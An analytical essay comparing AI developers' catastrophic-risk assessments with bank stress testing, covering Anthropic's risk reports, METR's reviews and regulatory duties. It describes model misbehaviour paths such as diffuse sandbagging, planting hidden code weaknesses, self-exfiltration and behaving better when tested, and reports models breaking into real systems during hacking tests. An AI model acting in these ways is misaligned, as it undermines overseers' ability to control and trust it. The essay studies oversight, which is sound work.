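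The safeguard is weaker still if the executive thinks rivals will build the same thing anyway, since speaking up would then mean losing the shares without making anyone safer. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Fear may even make people more short-sighted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites work by Growiec and Prettner which finds that, as the risk of extinction rises, people become more impatient and invest less in reducing it.

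Bénabou's model of denial is more discouraging. In it, people have most reason to deny bad news when their fate depends on what others do and they cannot escape the result. Extinction is the extreme case, since a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still faces the same danger. By this reasoning, being exposed to everyone else's mistakes could make denial more tempting.

Many smaller catastrophes would also leave the people responsible unharmed. A pandemic or a long power grid failure could kill many people but spare most AI executives. The comparison with bankers is fairly accurate for such events.

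### Warning about AI, vouching for a model

Leaders of AI companies have talked publicly about disaster since at least 2023. That May, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), was one of the two who supported Coxon. According to Fortune (2026), he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

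A 10 per cent chance over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, twice the yearly chance of insolvency that European rules allow an insurer, which Trout gives as 1 in 200. Nobody who gives such a figure is treating the danger as zero. People outside the companies give similar figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent academic researcher, who in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20 per cent. In a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences that year, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Some of those researchers presumably worked for AI companies, but the leaders' general estimates still don't look unusually complacent.

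A company can believe all this and still call its current model safe. It may be right, if the danger lies in stronger systems not yet built. But each model might also carry a small share of the danger. Suppose the industry releases forty major models in a decade, with a 10 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over them. Each release then has a risk of about 1 in 380. Developers who treated anything below 1 per cent as negligible would approve all forty, despite the combined risk of 10 per cent. Häggström gives a similar warning about a limit of 2 per cent. If every new model reached that limit, extinction would be more likely than not after thirty-five releases.

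A general warning also costs a company less than a specific one. Amodei can give a figure for the risk from AI as a whole without withdrawing a product, but if Anthropic found its latest model too dangerous to sell, it would lose revenue immediately. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the hopeful tone of one of his essays a "strange way to present" such a belief.

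Before Anthropic's prospectus appeared, the investor Azeem Azhar said that including the risk would be the best test of whether the company believed its own warnings, SiliconANGLE reported. The website The State of AI expected the company's lawyers to describe extinction in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thought it had mentioned the subject only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot".

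Azhar's test is weaker than it looks because investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, which gives the company a reason to include it. A bank's directors had the opposite incentive, to leave risks out, when they wrote their minutes. The prospectus shows that Anthropic did not deny the danger when addressing investors, but it is little evidence of what the company would give up to reduce that danger.

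### The charge of exaggeration

Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by making them sound frighteningly powerful. The State of AI agrees that talk of doom has been good for the company, though it doubts that Coxon's resignation was a stunt. If the critics are right, AI developers have a reason that no bank had to overstate danger, since a bank gains nothing by telling depositors that it might collapse.

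*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, argues that a focus on extinction in the distant future may prevent people from dealing with the harm AI does today. One of the three is a vice-president at Google, so some people inside the industry are sceptical about extinction too. But the danger looks less distant now that Anthropic's models do a growing share of the company's research.

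A developer can exaggerate how powerful its models are and still suffer from disaster myopia. The chance of a catastrophe is roughly the chance that a model is powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the chance that the safeguards then fail. A developer that wants to impress customers gains by overstating the first chance and understating the second, because customers want a powerful product that its maker can control. Suppose the true chances are 20 per cent and 10 per cent, so the risk is 2 per cent. A developer that claimed 40 per cent and 1 per cent would make AI sound more alarming, but would put the risk at only 0.4 per cent.

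This pattern is possible, but there is no evidence that any developer follows it. Hubinger's statement isn't evidence of it, because he was also pessimistic about the safeguards.

### Häggström's four motives

Häggström thinks AI leaders are aware of the risk, since they have talked about it so much. He suggests four reasons why they carry on anyway. They may think somebody else will build the technology if they don't, or that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first. They may have a macho confidence that they can handle it. And they respond to short-term commercial incentives. He believes all four contribute, but warns that guessing at other people's psychology is risky and may be unfair to them.

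Of these motives, confidence is closest to disaster myopia, and it concerns a company's ability to control its own models more than the danger of AI in general. The belief that somebody else will do it and the commercial incentives could drive a company forward even if it estimated the risk perfectly. Häggström compares the combination of these two motives to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both cooperate.

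Häggström puts the present risk well into double figures, considers it morally unacceptable, and wants developers to prove that it is small before they release a model. When Coxon made similar charges, Anthropic replied that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks". It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its scaling policy in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Richards and colleagues would presumably think Häggström's figure far too high.

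Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the chance of extinction were below 2 per cent, because AI might protect people from the many other threats to humanity. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't justify the level of risk the industry itself estimates, since Hubinger's estimate is more than five times Aaronson's limit.

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals could justify staying in the race at a higher risk than that, if the risk would be even higher without Anthropic. A developer that relies on this argument doesn't need to call its own models safe, but it does need to work out how dangerous they are. If its own share of the risk were large enough, the world would be better off if it stopped, whatever its rivals did.

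## What have AI developers said about their own catastrophic failure?

An AI developer that keeps competing because it trusts itself more than its rivals needs to estimate how dangerous its own models are. Regulators in Europe and California now require the largest developers to explain how they make that estimate, and Anthropic has published its reasoning at length.

### The legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

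A signatory must examine at least four dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it writes scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of the harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The estimate can be a number, a score or a description in words. Like a British bank, the signatory sets its own criteria for what is acceptable. It then sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead and describes the foreseeable conditions in which the justification would no longer hold.

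California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition covers models that help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses whether its models could do any of this, and must publish a summary of its assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months.

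SB 53 doesn't require developers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely called a real danger remote could probably rely on that exemption. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, is due to take effect in January 2027.

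SB 53 also penalises a developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. Anthropic has written a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

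### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic published its first argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. The report concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's next general assessment, in February 2026, also rated the risk from misalignment very low. By the August *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), the rating had risen to "low".

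The August report covers three dangers: a misaligned model in a position to do great harm, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about the first is the most formal and mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's top model at the time, and a more powerful internal model that the company calls Model 2.

Anthropic distinguishes harm it could reverse from harm it could not, and harm from models working inside the company from harm through customers. One path to catastrophe it describes is "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly poor work across many tasks, such as safety research, so that no single failure stands out. An earlier report in the series, on Claude Opus 4.6, includes other paths, in which a model plants hidden weaknesses in code, corrupts its successors' training data, or copies itself out of the company's control.

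The argument consists of eight claims. These are the ones that carry most of the weight.

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Does the model have strong abilities to act covertly? | Unlikely |
| Is it severely misaligned in all situations without anyone knowing? | Very unlikely |
| If so, would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | Somewhat likely |
| If it is misaligned only in some situations, or in ways already known, would safeguards prevent one? | Likely |
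| Has Anthropic considered the right threats? | Sufficiently |

Anthropic gives four reasons for the "very unlikely" in the second row. Its earlier models did not turn out to be severely misaligned. Its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes suggests that such a flaw would be somewhat unlikely, as do the methods it used to train these models. It also tested the finished models and concluded that they were unlikely to have the flaw.

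Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they would not all fail together. If models have become good at recognising tests, the reassuring record of earlier models and the test results of new ones could both be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem in a list of four limitations, which includes the possibilities that models recognise tests more often or have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that dangerous tendencies might appear suddenly as models grow.

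The wording also allows very different estimates. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100 and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to work succeed three times in four, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 1 in 400. If the same words mean 1 in 20 and three times in five, the chance is 1 in 50, which is eight times as high.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews Anthropic's admissions, some of them embarrassing. The company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let agents with access to sensitive resources work unmonitored. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. Developers read this reasoning to see what a model intends, but a model graded on it may learn to write what graders like.

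The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this lapse as the company's most serious admission. The filters are meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on 133 million chats by contractors. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this if it only wanted to reassure people, but the gap also shows how long a safeguard can be missing while a company believes it is in place.

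In a smaller correction, Anthropic amended its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April. The amendment explained that staff had tested only one key component of the company's monitoring system against attack, not the full system. Lehman's stress tests were also real but partial, though its regulator received no such correction.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, has reviewed these arguments since the pilot. It gave its view of the August argument on 20 October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. It thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or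 alignment training.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They had read the internal version, and examples in it that the public version left out made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their own review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal report and could not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic sent comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but kept its conclusions. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had announced that it would give independent evaluators much more access.

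METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons, which affect how long the conclusion will hold. Two developers might each have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that it is dangerously misaligned | 20% | 0.4% |
| Chance that the safeguards then fail | 50% | 50% |
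| Risk | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk once the next model is certainly capable enough | 10% | 0.2% |

If METR is right, Anthropic is more like the first developer, and its low rating could become badly out of date with the next model or two.

The capability argument also has a weakness. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but it did not have enough hard tasks to find one. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model's results fitted the existing trend and partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

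METR had also raised doubts about the alignment tests earlier, when it reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the tests were, since a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. The same clean result can justify very different verdicts depending on that sensitivity. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and the model then passes every test. The chance falls to about 0.6 per cent if the tests would catch 95 per cent of such models, but only to 5.3 per cent if they would catch half.

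The automation of research has been a harder case. After reading Anthropic's February argument, METR (2026) reported that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

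METR had far better access for that second review, which was part of a wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, but readers cannot check much of the review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

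### Four break-ins

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July, the company had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times. Anthropic had been testing the models' hacking abilities and had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a testing partner's configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

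Anthropic's first explanation came close to dismissing the incidents. According to Mowshowitz, the company wrote to Congress that the configuration error explained them and that they were not "evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from this position in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, where it blamed both a security failure and two faults in the models: they had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic noted that it had described both faults in earlier documents about its models.

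So the company had identified the faults before they contributed to a break-in, much as the Nimrod team had listed its fire hazard. It is less clear whether anyone had connected the faults to this kind of accident. A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democrat, lists questions that Anthropic had failed to answer fully, including whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident.

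Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth break-in among them while collecting material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. In March, when METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That statement was correct, since the break-in happened during a test before the release. But part of the model's record looked clean only because nobody had yet searched it properly. A banker who counts quiet years can at least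 be sure there was no wave of defaults, because everyone would have noticed one without having to search.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the moving thresholds

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out their approach in frameworks, which are plans for handling dangerous models rather than assessments of particular ones. Under both frameworks, the company lists abilities that could lead to severe harm, tests each model for them, and applies stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given threshold.

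OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A danger must be plausible and measurable, among other criteria, to be tracked. OpenAI put sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in a second group, for further research, which has no comparable thresholds.

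Building thresholds around what can be measured is sensible. Lehman had a similar reason for leaving commercial property out of its stress tests, and the exclusion became dangerous when property became a large part of the business. OpenAI has continued to work on the gap. *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes how the company tests models, monitors them in training and in use, and has auditors try to make them misbehave. It also explains where each method falls short.

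The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also has a section on models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct, modify or shut them down. The company reviews the safety argument for some models that could speed up AI research before using them widely in-house, as well as before releasing them.

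Each company has left itself some room to loosen its safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 version allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk. In the same version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger and left it to its other rules. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the recommended measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, also because of rivals.

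The companies argue that one developer's restraint would achieve little if others carried on; they don't rely on calling a catastrophe implausible to justify any of these changes. This is closer to openly accepting a risk than to dismissing it, except that most of the people who would bear the loss have no say in the decision. Anthropic also updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons between its February and August reports. Readers can check whether such a change matters by applying the old and new thresholds to the same model and seeing whether the results differ.

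### Four checks

A developer that has honestly concluded that the risk is low may use the same words as one that would rather not examine it. The following four questions help tell them apart.

The first is whether the scenario is specific. Michael Roseman could tell MF Global's directors which demands for cash would ruin the firm, so they had something definite to argue about. A statement that AI "could pose serious risks" gives nobody anything to check or guard against.

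Stating a probability also helps, because the same words can describe very different levels of risk. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his online name, So8res (2026). He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest Amodei came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". That may be consistent with Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, but few listeners would have guessed that figure from his words.

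A developer giving an honest estimate should also say what evidence would change it. If no test result could raise the estimate, the tests don't really support it. The last question is whether any finding has changed a decision, which is the hardest thing to fake because changing a decision usually costs money.

| | Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 |
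|---|---|---|---|
| Specific scenario? | Yes, with separate paths for internal and external use | Partly, through abilities linked to kinds of harm | Partly, in the same way |
| Probability? | In words, such as "low" | No | No |
| Evidence that would change the conclusion? | Yes, but METR doubts that the methods would detect it | Test results above a threshold | Test results above an early-warning level |
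| Changed decision? | Higher rating and new precautions, but no general slowdown | Stronger safeguards on some models | Stronger safeguards on some models |

The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because a framework can't contain findings about a model that doesn't exist yet. It also favors them a little, because neither framework commits the company to a verdict that events could prove wrong. Anthropic did commit to one, a rating it had to raise six months later.

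Anthropic does best on the first question, fairly well on the last, and worst on the third. It has told readers how it might be mistaken, which is more than the banks did before 2008. But if METR's doubts are justified, a dangerous model could produce much the same test results as a safe one, and the rating would stay at "low" when it should rise.

A further complication with the second question is that the estimates cover different systems. Anthropic's rating covers the models it had in July, whereas Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent covers everything the industry might build in a decade. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building, and that such fears are not a fringe view. Staff can be terrified of later models and still consistently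 call the present ones low-risk. A series of ratings that each cover a single set of models may therefore never include the figure that worries staff most.

### Safeguards applied early and models held back

All three companies have taken precautions before they were sure they needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. That July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm. In August Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with weapons, and added safeguards while it investigated.

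These decisions don't fit the pattern of dismissal. The AI developers added protection when their evidence was uncertain, unlike MF Global's directors, who raised the limit after an uncertain warning. In his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic took actions that were good for safety and very costly commercially, including strong biological safeguards and support for SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular. Mowshowitz accepts that these actions cost the company a great deal, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

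Amodei also defended delaying Mythos, a model that is markedly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their systems first. Anthropic would have had no reason to hold back its best product if it had regarded its own failure scenarios as a formality.

Model 2 is weaker evidence. Anthropic says it has no plans to release it, but a company can decline to release a model for many reasons, including the cost of running it. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm through external use unlikely compared with harm from models working inside the company, so by its own reckoning, withholding the model from customers leaves most of the danger from misalignment in place. Axios reports that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly, even as it raised its estimate of the risk.

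Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given an outside organization, METR, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes this pilot, in which the companies shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

### MIRI's criticism

The most thorough criticism of the frameworks came in April 2025 from Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit best known for arguing that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in disaster. Their paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, examined documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compared AI development to walking into a minefield, where a careful walker avoids the mines that a detector can find,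 tries to build a better detector, and allows for the mines that it still misses. They thought the frameworks mostly dealt with the dangers that developers can detect, made some attempt to improve detection, and largely ignored the dangers that would still be missed.

Collman and colleagues showed how the companies' wording hid the fact that their safeguards depend on their own risk assessments. Google DeepMind, for example, described the safeguards it would apply to models that pose severe risks. Collman and colleagues inserted the missing words, so that the sentence referred to models that "we assess to" pose such risks. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it can't prove that the model lacks one, and none of the frameworks adequately allowed for dangerous models that pass the tests.

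Collman and colleagues also objected that the companies listed risks without estimating the total risk. Anthropic had promised a compelling case that no threat it had left out posed a substantial risk, yet in the same framework it set aside the danger of highly persuasive AI because nobody understood it well enough. They argued that poor understanding justified giving a wide range of probabilities, but not leaving the danger out. They added that a defence covering 99 per cent of the possible attacks might succeed only 1 per cent of the time against a system that searches for gaps.

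The petroleum industry, as they describe it, handles this better. It calls a risk "unknown" if the organisation had not expected it, even if some employee knew about it. Once the organisation has documented the risk, management must either sign for it or adopt a plan to reduce it. That rule would have applied to the trial stress tests that Lehman's staff emailed to one another in the firm's last weeks.

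Collman and colleagues wanted every developer to publish five things: its estimate of the total risk it imposes, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests raise false alarms or miss real dangers, how much remaining risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each figure. They suspected that an honest total would be unacceptable, and that companies therefore had a strong incentive not to calculate one. But they could only guess how much honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism each contributed to the gaps.

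Anthropic has since addressed some of these criticisms. It now publishes an overall rating and a list of ways it might be wrong. In its August report, it claims to have considered the right threats and discusses the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. It still states its main conclusions in words rather than numbers. METR's doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests are close to MIRI's complaint that dangerous models could pass such tests.

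One argument for the frameworks is that the numbers MIRI wants are hard to produce. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and a precise figure can mislead more than a vague word. Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a model because it publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure. But NASA's managers once put the chance of losing a shuttle about a thousand times lower than their engineers did, and a developer under commercial pressure could understate its risk in the same way.

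A threshold avoids some of this trouble because people can agree on it without agreeing on a probability. Someone who puts the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent can both accept that a model needs stronger protection if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on thresholds before they knew whether their models had crossed them, and neither had to decide first how likely a catastrophe was. This works only as long as the company doesn't move the threshold when a model reaches it.

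## What makes a failure scenario harder to dismiss?

A failure scenario can be harder to dismiss when a supervisor sets the size of the loss. In its 2026 exercise, the European Central Bank fixed the loss for 110 banks and asked them how it might come about. This can help whether directors misjudge a danger or have reasons to ignore it, because they can no longer avoid the subject by calling the loss itself implausible. An AI developer, by contrast, can move a threshold that it set for itself.

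Most other remedies address only one cause. Holding back bonuses, for example, may deter a manager from hiding a danger, but it can't reveal one that nobody has noticed.

### Starting from the loss

According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), each bank had to find a geopolitical scenario that would cut its CET1 ratio by three percentage points. The ratio compares a bank's best-quality capital with its assets, counting risky assets more heavily than safe ones. If the invented bank's assets of 100 count as 60 on this measure, its capital of 10 gives it a ratio of 16.7 per cent. A three-point fall would mean losing 1.8 of that capital, which is serious but far from fatal.

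The ECB based the target on the previous fifteen to twenty years, which included the 2008 crisis and the euro area's debt crisis. When a national banking sector in the EU lost capital in a given year, the median fall in its capital ratio was about 225 to 250 basis points. About a fifth of banks chose a loss larger than 300 basis points. Before 2008, by contrast, the "severe" scenarios that the Basel Committee reviewed typically involved losses of no more than one quarter's earnings.

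The ECB also barred banks from assuming any government support that governments had not already approved, because it thought a prudent bank should not count on a rescue. Banks could still assume that central banks would change interest rates. The ban addressed one of the excuses Haldane heard from the banker at his seminar, that the authorities would have to step in anyway. A bank could still privately expect help, but it could no longer use that expectation to make its results look better.

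The ECB gives every bank the same scenario in its regular tests. It explained in December 2025 that this makes the results comparable, but that the shared scenario may not be the worst one for a particular bank. In the reverse test, each bank looked for its own scenario. Most produced scenarios that made economic sense, involving wars, broken supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks.

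About a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. The strait closed less than three months after the ECB set the test. Some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, according to *Crisis?*, a Risk.net article (Pielichata, 2026). That may have been reasonable, because the ECB had asked each bank for the scenario that mattered most to it, not the most likely one, and a bank that lends to exporters may have more to fear from tariffs. Some of the banks that mentioned the strait may also have added it after it closed. Still, because 110 banks looked for scenarios separately, they were less likely to all overlook the same one.

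### A safe bank or an insensitive model

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the required loss. The ECB points out that a bank that needs a statistically implausible shock may have few risks, or its models may respond too weakly to the scenario and could miss real dangers.

Suppose two banks both report that output would have to fall by 12 per cent before they lost 1.8. The first really does lose 0.15 for each percentage point that output falls. The second loses 0.6, but its model also gives 0.15 because the bank fitted it to calm years. The second bank would therefore lose 1.8 if output fell by only 3 per cent, which is milder than the 3.8 per cent that Haldane gives as Britain's 1-in-25-year stress. Its directors would be wrong to conclude that the bank was safe just because a 12 per cent fall is absurd.

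The scenario alone can't show which bank has the poor model, but a supervisor could run both models on a past recession and compare the results with the banks' actual losses. It could also run several banks' models on the same scenario and question any bank whose projected losses looked oddly small for the loans it held. In 2009 Haldane proposed regular common scenarios, partly so that banks could compare their models. The ECB's two kinds of test complement each other because a common scenario can expose an insensitive model, and a reverse test can find a danger that the common scenario left out.

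When an AI developer struggles to find a path to catastrophe, its model may likewise be safe or its tests may be weak, and METR has doubts about how sensitive Anthropic's tests are. Developers have no past catastrophes to check their tests against, but they can train a model to secretly misbehave and give it to testers who don't know what is wrong with it. If the testers miss the flaw, the developer has reason to trust its other clean results less. Even if they find it, the tests might still miss a flaw that arose by itself, since a planted flaw may be easier to find.

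### Optimism about the rescue

The weaknesses that the ECB found were mostly in the parts of the exercise that it had left to the banks.

| Part of the exercise | Who decided | What the ECB found |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss | ECB set the minimum | About a fifth of banks chose more |
| New government support | ECB ruled it out | – |
| The event and its effects | Bank | Mostly sensible, but sometimes not clearly connected to the bank's most exposed loans |
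| Strain on cash | Bank | Several banks projected very little |
| Growth of the business | Bank | Some banks were too optimistic about expanding in a crisis |
| Rescue measures | Bank | Plausible in isolation, but sometimes too optimistic for a general crisis |

Some of the projections were mild, as the cash figures show. European banks must hold enough liquid assets to cover a month of the outflows expected in a crisis. The median bank started with 186 per cent of that amount and still had 163 per cent a year into its own scenario. Yet creditors are likely to withdraw money from a bank that has just lost much of its capital.

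The banks also had to say how they would respond. Of these, 59 per cent planned to cut or suspend dividends, 40 per cent to sell loans or other assets, and 22 per cent to raise new capital. Some banks didn't estimate what their measures would achieve. The others estimated that their measures would make up for a material share of the loss. The ECB thought some of these estimates were too optimistic, for example where a bank assumed it could sell loans or raise capital at ambitious prices in a bad market.

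Forty per cent of 110 banks is 44 banks, all looking for buyers. If the invented bank sells loans of 10 at a discount of 2 per cent, it loses 0.2. If so many banks sell that the discount reaches 20 per cent, it loses 2, which is more than the 1.8 it was trying to repair. Planning on the smaller discount repeats the fallacy of composition that misled lenders in the 1970s, when each bank thought it could leave a country in time.

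The pattern is consistent with the ECB having shifted the banks' optimism from the scenario to the response, but the exercise doesn't establish this, because the same banks may have been just as hopeful about their rescue plans in earlier years. The ECB found the problem only in some cases, and it is an easy mistake to make honestly, since someone planning for one bank naturally thinks about that bank.

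A supervisor could close this gap by also testing the banks' responses. Haldane suggested running a stress test in rounds, with the responses in one round changing the conditions in the next. If 44 banks planned to sell loans, the supervisor would lower the price of loans and ask them all to recalculate. He described this kind of test as a cross between a stress test and a war game. He also wanted supervisors to ask executives how well their defences would work if every bank needed them at once.

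The ECB said the results would not change its guidance on how much capital a bank should hold. But poor work could count against a bank in the yearly review of its governance and so raise its binding capital requirement. A bank therefore had little reason to hide a damaging scenario and some reason to analyse it properly. In Levitt and Snyder's model, employees report bad news honestly when the employer doesn't act on it, which suggests why this approach might help. The drawback is that a bank could describe a serious weakness well and then do nothing about it.

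A regulator could set AI developers a similar exercise by telling each one to assume that its model had contributed to an incident and to explain how. The incident might be one that killed more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion of damage, the figures in California's SB 53. The regulator would rule out the assumptions that developers would most like to make, instead of ruling out government support. For example, a developer could not assume that its tests were accurate or that it noticed the problem in time.

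Neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice calls for this. The exercise would also need an agreed measure of loss. Banks have capital ratios, but definitions of severe harm from AI vary widely. OpenAI's definition of severe economic harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than a hundred times California's figure. Two developers might both report finding no path to a severe loss and mean very different things.

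### Measure and confront

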